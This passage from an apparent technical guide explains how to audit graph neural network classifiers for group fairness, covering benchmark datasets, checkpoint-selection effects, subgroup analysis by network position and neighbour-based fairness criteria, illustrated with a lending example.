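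Zhu and colleagues ran all three models ten times on German, Recidivism (another name for Bail) and NBA, a network of basketball players. Both partial models had a smaller ΔDP than the full GCN but were less accurate. They argue that a model trained on part of the data inherits only that part's bias. The lower accuracy allows a simpler explanation, since a model that has learned little often makes similar predictions for everyone.

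### Results on six common datasets

Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, compared an MLP with a GCN on the six datasets most used in research on fair graph models. They tuned each model separately, trying two to five layers for the MLP and one to three for the GCN. The table gives averages over five seeds, with the spread across runs after the ± sign. Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

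| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔDP, MLP | ΔDP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 7.3 ± 6.4 | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 3.3 ± 3.2 | 28.8 ± 9.5 |
| Bail | 88.1 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.9 | 4.4 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 1.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 ± 1.9 | 73.6 ± 0.8 | 2.3 ± 4.5 | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 3.6 | 9.6 ± 1.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 ± 1.1 | 69.4 ± 0.2 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 1.0 | 1.9 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
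| Pokec-n | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 11.6 ± 1.1 |
| NBA | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 3.3 ± 1.5 |

On German, using the edges added a large gap without improving accuracy. The base rates of men and women there differ by only 7.5 points, which is the ΔDP a perfect classifier would have, and the GCN's ΔDP was about five times that. On Bail, the GCN was less accurate than the model without edges and had a larger ΔDP. ΔEO hardly changed, so an audit of equal opportunity alone would have missed the increase in ΔDP.

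On the two Pokec networks, the GCN was more accurate and had somewhat larger gaps. ΔDP on Pokec-n was 1.3 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.6 points based on the spread across five runs, so the difference could be chance.

The two fairness measures moved in opposite directions on NBA, but the dataset is too small for either change to mean much. The published accuracies imply a test set of 213 players, roughly 157 in one group and 56 in the other. The standard error of ΔDP from the choice of players alone is about 8 points. The spreads in the table are much smaller because each seed gives the model new starting weights but keeps the same test players.

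Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem with all six datasets is that the edges lack useful information. Their results support this for German, Bail and Credit, but not for the three real networks, where the GCN was 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the MLP.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes the gap

A model's accuracy and fairness both change during training, so the reported gap depends on when training stops. Qian and colleagues found that published code used three rules for choosing a checkpoint. They applied all three to NIFTY, a bias-reduction method, on the German dataset.

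| Rule | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps among checkpoints above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

Changing only the selection rule moved ΔDP between 2.6 and 8.2 points, a range wide enough to reverse many published rankings. The paper that introduced NIFTY used the lowest loss for its own method and the highest AUC for a rival, FairGNN. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The rules also rank differently on German, where Qian and colleagues report ΔDP values of 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9 in an appendix, in the order of the table.

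They propose one checkpoint-selection rule for all methods. It keeps checkpoints whose validation accuracy, AUC and F1 score all reach a set percentage of that model's best values, then picks the one with the smallest sum of ΔDP and ΔEO. The percentage starts at 95% and falls in steps to 90%. As printed, the procedure continues to 90% even if it has already found a candidate, so it returns the fairest checkpoint that reaches 90%.

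This rule has a serious weakness when most people have the same label. A model that predicts the positive label for everyone has a ΔDP and ΔEO of zero, so no other checkpoint can have smaller gaps. In Credit, 77.9% of people have the positive label (no default), so this model has an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 score of 87.6%. It also passes the AUC threshold if its scores rank people well, even though they are all above the cut-off.

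The MLP's results on Credit fit this explanation almost exactly. Four runs with 77.9% accuracy and a ΔDP of zero, plus one with 73.0% accuracy and a ΔDP of 11.3 points, would give the published accuracy of 76.9 ± 1.9% and ΔDP of 2.3 ± 4.5 points. In four of the five runs, the MLP almost certainly predicted that nobody would default. In the other run, its accuracy and ΔDP were about the same as the GCN's. The MLP's apparent fairness advantage on Credit therefore comes mostly from runs in which it gave everyone the same prediction.

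The same problem may affect German, where 70% of people have the positive label. Approving everyone would give an F1 score of 82.4%, almost the same as the MLP's 82.3%. Selecting by AUC alone does not prevent the problem either. On NBA, that rule chose a FairGNN checkpoint that predicted no player earned more than the median. Its AUC of 79.8% was the highest among the checkpoints chosen by any rule, but its accuracy was 47.9%, and both gaps were zero.

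To test whether the graph causes a gap, it is safer to choose checkpoints by a rule that ignores fairness, such as the lowest validation loss. Choosing the fairest checkpoint is itself a way of reducing bias, and it may help one model more than the other. The auditor should also report each group's approval rate, which would reveal a model that approves everyone.

### Graphs made from tables

The German, Bail and Credit datasets were originally tabular. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) turned them into graphs by connecting the most similar pairs of records.

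| Dataset | People | Label | Sensitive attribute | Similarity needed for an edge (share of maximum) | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | good or bad credit risk | gender | 80% | 44 |
| Bail | 18,876 defendants | bail or no bail | race | 60% | 34 |
| Credit | 30,000 card holders | default or no default | age | 70% | 96 |

Each edge in these graphs is calculated from two people's features, so it adds no new fact about either of them. For example, Ana and Eva would be neighbours because their records are identical, even though they have never met. Averaging over similar people can still reduce noise, but it can't reproduce the effect of friends, relatives or business contacts.

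The edges can still connect people of the same group more often than chance would. Qian and colleagues list the share of edges between each combination of group and label. The table below adds up these shares and compares the totals with what random connections would produce, using the same method as for the lender's five applicants.

| Dataset | Edges joining the same label | Expected by chance | Edges joining the same group | Expected by chance |
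|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59% | 56% | 80% | 59% |
| Bail | 78% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Credit | 74% | 70% | 96% | 91% |

In the German dataset, a client's neighbours give almost no information about the client's credit risk but a lot about their gender. A GCN trained on this graph should therefore gain a gap but no accuracy, and it did. Neighbours may be informative about gender because it is one of the recorded attributes and so could have influenced which clients counted as similar.

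Bail does not fit this explanation. Its edges mix the two racial groups almost at random, but the GCN's ΔDP was still 6.7 points larger than the MLP's. The type of graph model may matter more here. Agarwal and colleagues tested five types on Bail. GraphSAGE, which keeps each node's own record separate from the neighbourhood average, had a ΔDP of 1.8 points and an AUC of 91.3%, compared with 8.5 points and 86.5% for a GCN. Part of the GCN's gap may therefore arise because it cannot give neighbours less weight.

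The models' ranking by ΔDP changes between datasets. On German, ΔDP ranged from 14.9 points for GIN, a graph model that can adjust the weight of a node's own record, to 41.9 for the GCN. On Credit, the GCN had the smallest ΔDP of the five. A lender should therefore run the test with the type of graph model it plans to use.

Results on these datasets show that redundant edges can create a gap. This is a useful warning for anyone who builds a graph from a table, which *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) describes as common practice in this field. But the results provide little evidence about how bias spreads through real relationships, and they are a poor reason to use a bias-reduction method for graphs, because a developer could delete the edges instead.

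### Networks with real ties

Dai and Wang built the other three datasets from real connections. Pokec-z and Pokec-n each contain a sample of users from one province, taken from 2012 data on the Slovak social network Pokec. The model predicts a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute is which of the province's two main regions the user lives in. NBA covers 403 players connected by their relationships on Twitter. The model predicts whether a player earns more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute is whether the player is from the US.

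If edges formed at random, the group sizes would give a sensitive homophily of about 54% in Pokec-z, 59% in Pokec-n and 61% in NBA. The actual values are about 95% in both Pokec networks and 73% in NBA, so edges follow region very strongly in Pokec but follow nationality only moderately in NBA.

Dai and Wang ran an early version of the test on these three networks, with five runs per model. Adding DeepWalk embeddings to the MLP's input increased both accuracy and ΔDP on all three.

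| Dataset | Accuracy: MLP / with DeepWalk / GCN | ΔDP: MLP / with DeepWalk / GCN | ΔEO: MLP / with DeepWalk / GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.3 / 68.6 / 70.2 | 3.8 / 6.9 / 9.9 | 2.2 / 4.0 / 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | 63.1 / 66.3 / 70.5 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 9.6 | 7.1 / 9.9 / 12.8 |
| NBA | 63.6 / 66.1 / 71.2 | 6.0 / 10.9 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 8.8 / 17.8 |

The edges widened the Pokec gaps much more in Dai and Wang's experiments than in Qian and colleagues'. On Pokec-z, for example, the GCN added 6.1 points of ΔDP, compared with 2.0. One difference is that Dai and Wang trained on only 500 labelled users.

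Published results for the same type of model differ by far more than the spread across seeds. On Pokec-n, a GCN had a ΔDP of 9.6 points in Dai and Wang's experiments, 7.8 in Qian and colleagues' and 1.6 in *The Devil is in the Data*, where Zhu and colleagues ran it under their own settings. The spread across runs was below 1 point in all three. The spread across seeds does not reflect differences in the data split, the tuning or the version of the graph.

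The versions of Pokec-z differ in size. Edge counts for the full network range from 617,958 to 1,303,712, though the highest is exactly twice another published count, so it probably counts each edge in both directions. Some studies use a much smaller sample of about 7,700 users. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) lists both sizes. In the large versions, only about 10% of users have both a recorded group and a label, so most users affect the predictions but not the measured gaps.

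The Pokec datasets also have limits as a test of fairness. Dai and Wang removed users with no connections, so the data cannot be used to test how a graph model treats isolated people. Qian and colleagues criticise the merging of several fields of work into two labels. Region may also not be the attribute that matters most. With a GCN on Pokec-z, Zhu and colleagues measured a ΔDP of 5.0 points between regions, 3.1 between genders and 57.0 between users under 25 and older users. Whether the graphs are homophilic also depends on the attribute. *FairSample* describes both as heterophilic when gender defines the groups, meaning that links tend to join users of different genders.

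### New datasets

Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets in which the edges had to both improve accuracy and increase bias. Two are fully synthetic, with 5,000 nodes each. In one of these, Syn-1, the four combinations of group and label are equally likely, so the groups have almost identical base rates. An edge between two people with negative labels is twice as likely in group 0 as in group 1. The GCN correctly classified 95% of the people with negative labels in group 0 but only 79% in group 1, compared with 82% and 77% for the MLP. ΔDP was 1.8 points for the MLP and 11.0 for the GCN. Since the base rates were equal by design, this is strong evidence that uneven connections alone can create a gap.

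Three others are edited versions of German, Bail and Credit. In German, for example, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 edges between men with different labels and added 2,500 edges between people with the same gender and label. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%, and its ΔDP was 24.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the MLP. But the edits used people's true labels, so the new edges partly reveal those labels, and a lender could not build such a graph for applicants whose outcomes it does not know.

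The last two datasets come from Twitter. Occupation has 6,951 users who work in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The GCN raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.7%, but it also raised ΔDP from 21.4 points to 25.2 and ΔEO from 13.1 to 16.0. Sport has 3,508 athletes, and the task is to predict whether they play basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute.

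| Sport | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 66.9 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| GCN | 95.2 | 81.1 | 3.5 |
| Perfect classifier | 100 | 85.5 | 0 |

The perfect classifier's ΔDP follows from the published counts, in which 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other have the same label. The GCN's ΔDP of 81 points mainly reflects its accuracy, and it treats athletes with the positive label more equally than the MLP does. An auditor who used only ΔDP would wrongly conclude that the graph had made the model much less fair.

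These datasets were all designed or chosen to show the graph adding both accuracy and bias, so they are suitable for comparing bias-reduction methods but cannot show how often real networks have this effect.

### What researchers use now

Much work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on the older datasets. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) tests its method on German, Bail, Credit and both Pokec samples, and compares it with a GCN and seven bias-reduction methods but not with an MLP. Lee and colleagues use NBA, Bail, Credit and Pokec. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu and colleagues use Bail, Credit and Pokec, also without an MLP, although they call Bail and Credit artificially constructed. They attribute the weak performance of one stage of their method to the simple structure of these two graphs. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses NBA, Pokec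 and a different German graph that joins each client to the ten most similar ones.

*DHG-Bench* (2025) includes an MLP in its tests of models for hypergraphs, where one edge can join more than two nodes. The MLP ranked best on both fairness measures and worst on accuracy.

Sasaki offers larger alternatives built from the knowledge bases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, in which people are linked by relationships such as parent and child. The label is a person's occupation, and the sensitive attribute is nationality or gender. Sasaki compared eight methods, four graph models and three stopping rules, but again did not include an MLP. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was clearer than in the older datasets.

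In Wikidata, some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Among people with a known gender and label, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so even a perfect classifier would have a ΔDP of 56 points.

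## Looking for disparities inside the groups

A group's approval rate is an average over all its members, so the gap between two groups can be zero even when the model treats some members of one group much worse than similar members of the other. In a graph, this can happen to people in unusual positions, such as those whose contacts have different outcomes from their own.

The lender's model for 200 applicants approves 80% of the reliable people in each group, so ΔEO is zero. Suppose the lender splits the reliable people by whether at least half of their contacts will also repay.

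| Contacts who will repay | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 32 of 40 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 points in favour of group 2 |
| Fewer than half | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 points in favour of group 1 |
| All reliable applicants | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 |

The model refuses half of the reliable people in group 2 whose contacts mostly default, but an audit of whole groups would show no disparity because the two gaps cancel out. A large gap can also be hidden when it affects only a small share of each group. If 5% of each group were in some unusual position and the gap among them were 40 points, they would add only 2 points to ΔEO.

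*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier work on fair graph learning for improving fairness mostly at the level of the whole graph, even though graph models work on each node's local neighbourhood.

### Splitting a group by position

1. Measure each person's position in the graph that the model uses to make predictions.
2. Divide people into a few bins, and fix the boundaries before looking at the predictions.
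3. In each bin, compute every group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and record how many people each rate covers.
4. Report which group each gap favours, because absolute gaps would hide the reversal in the example.
5. Repeat the calculation for an MLP on the same people and bins to check whether the edges cause each gap.

Each group's performance matters as well as the gap between groups. In *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, a GraphSAGE model had an AUC of 0.742 for one gender and 0.722 for the other. A pretrained variant had a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.677 and 0.675, but it ranked credit risk less accurately for both genders.

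Three measures of position have the most evidence behind them.

| Position | Measure | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local homophily | Share of a person's contacts with the same label | The person's and their contacts' |
| Degree | Number of contacts | None |
| Distance to labelled people | How far a person is from the nearest person in the training data | None |

A lender can compute degree and distance when someone applies, but it can only compute local homophily afterwards, for people whose outcomes it has learned.

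Local homophily also makes ΔDP hard to interpret. A bin with low local homophily contains reliable people with unreliable contacts and unreliable people with reliable contacts. A graph model will tend to refuse the reliable people and approve the unreliable ones, so a group's approval rate in that bin depends heavily on the share of its members who are reliable. True and false positive rates avoid this problem because each is computed over only reliable or only unreliable people.

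### Contacts with different outcomes

Ness and colleagues found that graph models tend to misclassify people with low local homophily more often. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2025) ask whether local homophily also affects the gap between groups. They analyse a one-layer model that adds up the features of a node and its neighbours. Each node has one feature related to its label and another related to its group. In the training data, label and group always match, as if everyone in group 1 had repaid and everyone in group 2 had defaulted, so the model learns to use both features.

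They then consider two new people who will both repay, one from each group, with the same number of contacts and the same local homophily. The theorem gives the difference between their average scores for the correct label. Rearranged, it is

score gap = (k / n) × μₛ² / (μₗ² + μₛ²) × (1 + d(2h′ − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1)).

- k / n is the share of the training data with the same label as the two people.
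- μₗ and μₛ are the strengths of the label and group features.
- d is the number of contacts.
- h is the homophily of the training data, and h′ is the local homophily of the two people.

Suppose d is 10, h is 0.8, the two features are equally strong, and half the training data has the same label as the two people. The product of the first two factors is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the last denominator is 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7.

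| Local homophily of the two people | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 (typical) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.18 |
| 0 | −0.32 |

In Loveland and Koutra's formula, the gap shrinks to zero as local homophily falls from 0.8, then reverses, and exceeds its typical size only below 0.1. This does not support their summary of the theorem, which is that the gap grows as people's local homophily moves away from the typical level in either direction. Both the formula and the summary appear in the published conference version. The steps of the proof also seem to give a gap twice as large as the formula does throughout, which would not change the pattern.

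The score gap shrinks here because the favoured person's score gets worse, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. At a local homophily of 0.5, the contacts' features cancel out, leaving only the person's own record. At 0.2, the contacts outweigh that record, so the model tends to give a reliable member of group 1 the wrong label.

The theorem also assumes that a person's contacts belong to that person's group if they have the same label and to the other group if they don't. Eva's only contact, David, is in her group but has a different label, so the theorem does not cover her.

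### What happened on real networks

Loveland and Koutra tested the effect on three new datasets. They trained seven graph models on a random split of people into training and test sets, and on a split where most of the training people had common levels of local homophily and most of the test people had rare ones. They subtracted the MLP's ΔDP from each graph model's ΔDP to isolate the effect of the edges. The last column shows how much this difference rose from the random split to the other, averaged over the seven models.

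| Dataset | People | Label | Groups | Label homophily | Change in ΔDP relative to the MLP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 online workers | Banned from the platform or not | English or another main language | 58% | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 social network users | One of five types of job | Gender | 38% | +13.6 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 students | One of five majors | Gender | 39% | −3.4 |

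The change was larger when the training and test people differed more in local homophily. Loveland and Koutra call this relationship nearly linear, but their evidence comes from only three datasets.

The largest reported drop in fairness on real data, 24%, comes from FairGNN, a bias-reduction method, on Pokec-Fair. Its ΔDP was 70 points smaller than the MLP's with the random split and 46 points smaller with the rare positions, so it lost part of its advantage but was still much closer to parity. Across Tolokers-Fair and Pokec-Fair, 11 of the 14 results for rare positions still had a smaller ΔDP than the MLP.

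The ordinary graph models give clearer examples of harm. On Tolokers-Fair, the GCN's ΔDP went from 2 points below the MLP's to 7 points above. On Pokec-Fair, GraphSAGE's went from 15 points below to 8 points above. Some of each change could come from the MLP, whose ΔDP may differ between the two splits.

Loveland and Koutra also rewired the three networks to control local homophily. In rewired networks where most contacts shared a label, ΔDP relative to the MLP rose by 8.8 points on average when the test people had unusually dissimilar contacts. In those where most contacts had different labels, it fell by 5.4 points when the test people had unusually similar contacts. The largest change in the rewired networks was 30 points, for the bias-reduction method NIFTY on a version of Pokec-Fair in which most contacts shared a label.

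The theorem's formula implies the opposite in both cases. In a network with a homophily of 0.2, for example, people with a local homophily of 0.8 would have a score gap of −0.35, larger in magnitude than the typical 0.25. The experiments do not directly test the theorem, because they compare predictions for everyone, while the theorem compares average scores for people with the same label. Still, an auditor should not use the formula to decide which positions are safe to skip.

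### Models built for dissimilar neighbours

In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) audited models by node position on synthetic networks of 1,000 nodes. They sorted nodes into bins of width 0.2, both by the share of neighbours with the same label and by the share in the same group. They compared three models that average each node's record with those of its neighbours, including the GCN, with four designed to cope with dissimilar neighbours, including GraphSAGE.

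The models designed for dissimilar neighbours improved group fairness in those neighbourhoods by up to 25%. They helped most where almost all of a node's neighbours came from one group. In some of these networks, labels and groups were balanced, so any gap had to come from message passing.

The averaging models did worst where the two kinds of homophily differed, for example where, as with Eva, most of a person's neighbours were in the same group but had a different label. ΔDP was 18% worse there and ΔEO was 35% worse.

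The study also compared the two types of model on two real networks.

| Network | Type of model | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Averaging | 66 | 6 | 4 |
| Pokec-n | Designed for dissimilar neighbours | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| NBA | Averaging | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| NBA | Designed for dissimilar neighbours | 72 | 4 | 11 |

On Pokec-n, the two types of model began to differ in fairness among people with a local homophily below 0.4. This suggests that the choice of model matters most for people whose contacts have different outcomes from their own. Loveland and colleagues consider the NBA dataset too small to support conclusions. They also warn that a gap measured over a whole network can shrink without the model treating everyone in it equally.

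A follow-up, *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), found that models designed for nodes with dissimilar neighbours also perform more evenly across levels of local homophily.

### People with few contacts

*Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) uses the term structural fairness for questions about bias that comes from the shape of the network. Its main example is the advantage that well-connected nodes have over others.

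Subramonian and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the score for a person's correct label minus the score for a wrong one. If the average margin is positive,

probability of misclassification ≤ 1 / (1 + R),

where R is the square of the average margin divided by its variance. People are therefore safer if their margin is large or varies little. For a simplified one-layer model that averages neighbours' features,

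R ≥ m² / (2M(1 + 1/d)),

where d is the number of contacts, m is the average margin that the person's own record and their contacts' records produce together, and M is an upper limit on the variance from any one record. With m = 3 and M = 1, the limit on the probability of misclassification is:

| Contacts | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 40 | 19% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few contacts, because extra contacts don't reduce the variance from the person's own record. The contacts' labels can matter more than their number. If dissimilar contacts halve the average margin to 1.5, someone with ten contacts has a limit of 49%, which is worse than the limit for someone with one contact and the full margin.

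The cause is different in a GCN, which scales contacts by their degree. People with few contacts get scores that vary less but lie closer to the cut-off. A GCN can also learn more slowly from them, because the limit on how much one training step can change a person's loss is proportional to √d, where d is their number of contacts. Other things equal, the limit is half as large for someone with four contacts as for someone with 16. With enough training, the models still reached their maximum accuracy on the training data.

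Subramonian and colleagues tested three types of graph model on eight networks, two each of citations, co-authors, products bought together and linked Wikipedia pages. Nodes with more neighbours generally had lower test loss in all but the Wikipedia networks, where linked pages usually have different labels. This fits the theory, since extra neighbours are less useful when their labels differ from the node's own.

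*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 12 methods on the 20% of test nodes with the most neighbours and the 20% with the fewest. Most methods were more accurate on the well-connected nodes in the four networks it highlights, but the size of the gap depended on the network. GFT, a model pretrained on several graphs, had a gap of 14.6 points on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and 3.6 points on ElePhoto, a network of products. No method had the smallest gap on more than one of the four networks.

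None of the eight networks that Subramonian and colleagues used comes with demographic groups, so the consequences for group fairness have to be inferred. For example, suppose a model approves 90% of reliable people with at least five contacts and 60% of those with fewer, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of the reliable people in group 1 have at least five contacts, compared with 40% in group 2, the true positive rate is 84% for group 1 and 72% for group 2.

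ΔEO is then 12 points, the 40-point difference in connectedness multiplied by the 30-point difference in approval. The gap within each bin is zero. The split shows where the overall gap comes from, but reliable people in group 2 are still less likely to get a loan, and a report that gave only the gaps within bins would miss this.

### People far from any known outcome

A graph model learns from the people whose labels it has during training. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the error rate of any subgroup of unlabelled nodes. In simplified form, it is

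subgroup error ≤ training error + constant × ε + terms that shrink as the training set grows.

The training error also counts correct predictions with a narrow margin as mistakes. The distance ε is the largest distance from any subgroup member's averaged features to those of the nearest labelled person. Labelling more people reduces the last terms, but it reduces ε only if some of them are close to the subgroup members who were farthest from any labelled person.

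Suppose the lender knows the outcomes of only two of the five applicants, Ana and Chloe. The table gives the distance from each of the other three to Ana or Chloe, whichever is nearer, using bills paid and months of debt as coordinates.

| Applicant | Distance using own record | Distance after averaging with contacts | Steps in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| David | 8.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
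| Eva | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |

Eva's record is identical to Ana's, which is in the tabular model's training data. After message passing, Eva's representation is the furthest from those of people whose outcomes are known. David's own record is very unusual, but averaging it with Chloe's and Eva's brings his representation close to Chloe's.

The proof assumes that similar averaged features imply similar chances of each label, and that the labelled nodes represent the subgroup evenly. It covers models that finish averaging before they classify, which excludes the GCN.

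Ma and colleagues tested the prediction on three citation networks with four graph models, including a GCN. They labelled 20 papers per topic and divided 1,000 test papers into five equal subgroups by distance, repeating this 40 times. Accuracy fell as distance increased for every model on every network, except one model on Cora. The number of steps to the nearest labelled paper gave a similar pattern and is easier for a lender to compute.

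The MLP's accuracy also fell with distance, although it does not use the citations. Ma and colleagues suspected that papers near each other in the network also had similar features, and they tested this by adding random noise to the features. The pattern remained for the graph models, but for the MLP it disappeared on two networks and weakened on the third.

Ma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and the number of neighbours, which seems to conflict with the evidence on degree. But they had few labels and compared accuracy across fifths of the test papers, whereas Subramonian and colleagues trained on most of the nodes and looked at loss, which also reflects how confident a model is. When labels are scarce, distance to a labelled node may matter so much that it hides the effect of degree. A lender with few known outcomes should therefore check distance first.

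The choice of labelled examples can also bias predictions. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues picked well-connected papers as the labelled examples of one topic and poorly connected papers for the others. The graph models then wrongly assigned many more papers to the first topic, and the effect was much weaker for the MLP. Similarly, if a lender's known defaulters are well connected and its known repayers are not, a graph model could refuse too many people.

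Ma and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but lending could easily produce a gap between them. If a bank has lent mostly in group 1's communities and sensitive homophily is high, most members of group 2 will be far in the graph from anyone whose outcome is known. The study measured only accuracy, so the lender should compute true and false positive rates at each distance. It may have few outcomes to work with for the most distant people.

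### How this differs from an intersectional audit

Auditors of tabular models also look inside groups, usually by combining sensitive attributes such as gender and age. They do so for the same reason, since group fairness does not always prevent discrimination within subgroups (*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

Unlike age or gender, a person's position in a network depends partly on other people. When Farid applied with Eva as his only contact, her degree rose from one to two. If he repays his loan, her local homophily will rise from 0 to 0.5. Her distance to a known outcome can change when the lender learns whether someone near her has repaid. An auditor therefore has to recompute the bins whenever the graph or the set of labels changes, even if no applicant's own record has changed.

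People may also be unable to see or correct their position in the graph. An applicant can check the age listed in their credit file, but not whether most of their contacts have defaulted.

Some positions may contain few or no members of one group. If nearly everyone with fewer than three contacts belongs to group 2, the lender has almost nobody in group 1 to compare them with in that bin, but it can still compare these members of group 2 with better-connected ones.

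### Small cells and many comparisons

The cells that matter most are often the smallest, because few people occupy unusual positions. In Pokec-n, 98.5% of users have more than 60% of their contacts in their own group, so about 1,000 of the 66,569 users fall at or below that cut-off. Few of these have both a recorded region and a label. In NBA, the same cut-off leaves about 25 players.

In the lender's example, the 30-point gap among people whose contacts mostly default comes from comparing 20 people with 10. Its standard error is 18 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6 to 66 points, and the true gap could be zero. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point gap in true positive rates took about 1,220 people, so detecting one in each of five equal bins would take about 6,100. The real number is probably higher, because people in the same position may be connected to each other.

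Checking many bins also produces false alarms. With three measures of position and five bins each, an auditor makes 15 comparisons. If no true gap existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. If the standard error were also 18 points in every bin, the largest of the 15 measured gaps would exceed 36 points about half the time.

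One solution is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, this widens each interval by about half, so the lender's would run from −23 to 83 points. It is often better to choose two or three positions in advance, based on how the lender's model and labels work. Any gap found in a wider search needs confirming on new applicants.

The three measures (number of contacts, local homophily and distance to labelled people) are also related. Someone with one contact can only have a local homophily of 0 or 1, so the lowest and highest homophily bins contain many poorly connected people. These people may also be further from labelled ones. A gap that appears in the tables for all three measures may therefore be the same gap. To separate the effects, an auditor can split people by two measures at once, if the groups are large enough, or fit a regression that includes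 group and all three measures.

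## Deciding whether neighbours' attributes may count

A graph model, unlike a tabular one, can lower an applicant's score because of their friends' attributes, so a lender that uses one has to decide whether this is acceptable. Demographic parity and equalised odds do not settle the question, because a model can satisfy both and still penalise people for the group their friends belong to.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 40 of whom will repay. In both groups, half the applicants have friends mostly in group 1 and half have friends mostly in group 2. The model's decisions are the same for both groups and depend partly on those friends.

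| Applicant's friends | Reliable people approved | Unreliable people approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly group 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Mostly group 2 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| All | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

ΔDP, ΔEO and the equalised odds gap are all zero, but having friends in group 2 lowers a person's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, whichever group that person belongs to.

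The usual criteria detect this penalty only when people tend to have friends in their own group. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 had friends mostly in group 1, the approval rates would be 50% and 38%, a ΔDP of 12 points. The lender could close that gap with a lower cut-off for group 2, but people with mostly group 2 friends would still be approved less often than others in their own group.

Using a friend's group is also different from using a friend's record. The two-layer model from the first example refused Eva because of David's debts, and David is in her group. Most criteria researchers have proposed for networks concern the friend's group.

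### Comparing decisions with those of friends

*Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian, 2020) approaches fairness through how a decision looks to the people it affects. In its example, a college rejects two equally qualified students, and the one whose friends all got in has more reason to feel wronged.

Fairness perception compares each person's decision with the share of approvals among neighbours who have the same true label. It is 1 (fair) if the decision, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, is at least equal to that share, and 0 (unfair) otherwise. An approved person therefore always has a value of 1, and a refused person has a value of 0 if the lender approved even one of those neighbours. Fairness visibility is a group's average fairness perception, and fairness visibility parity requires this average to be the same for all groups.

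Six people apply for loans, and all of them would repay. Gina, Hugo and Iris are in group 1 and all know one another. Jon, Kira and Leo are in group 2. Iris knows Jon, Jon knows Kira, and Kira knows Leo. The lender approves Gina and Hugo and refuses the other four.

Iris has two approved friends, so her value is 0. Jon, Kira and Leo know only people the lender refused, so their values are all 1. Group 2 has perfect fairness visibility even though the lender approved none of its members. The table shows what happens when people can also compare themselves with friends of friends, and so on.

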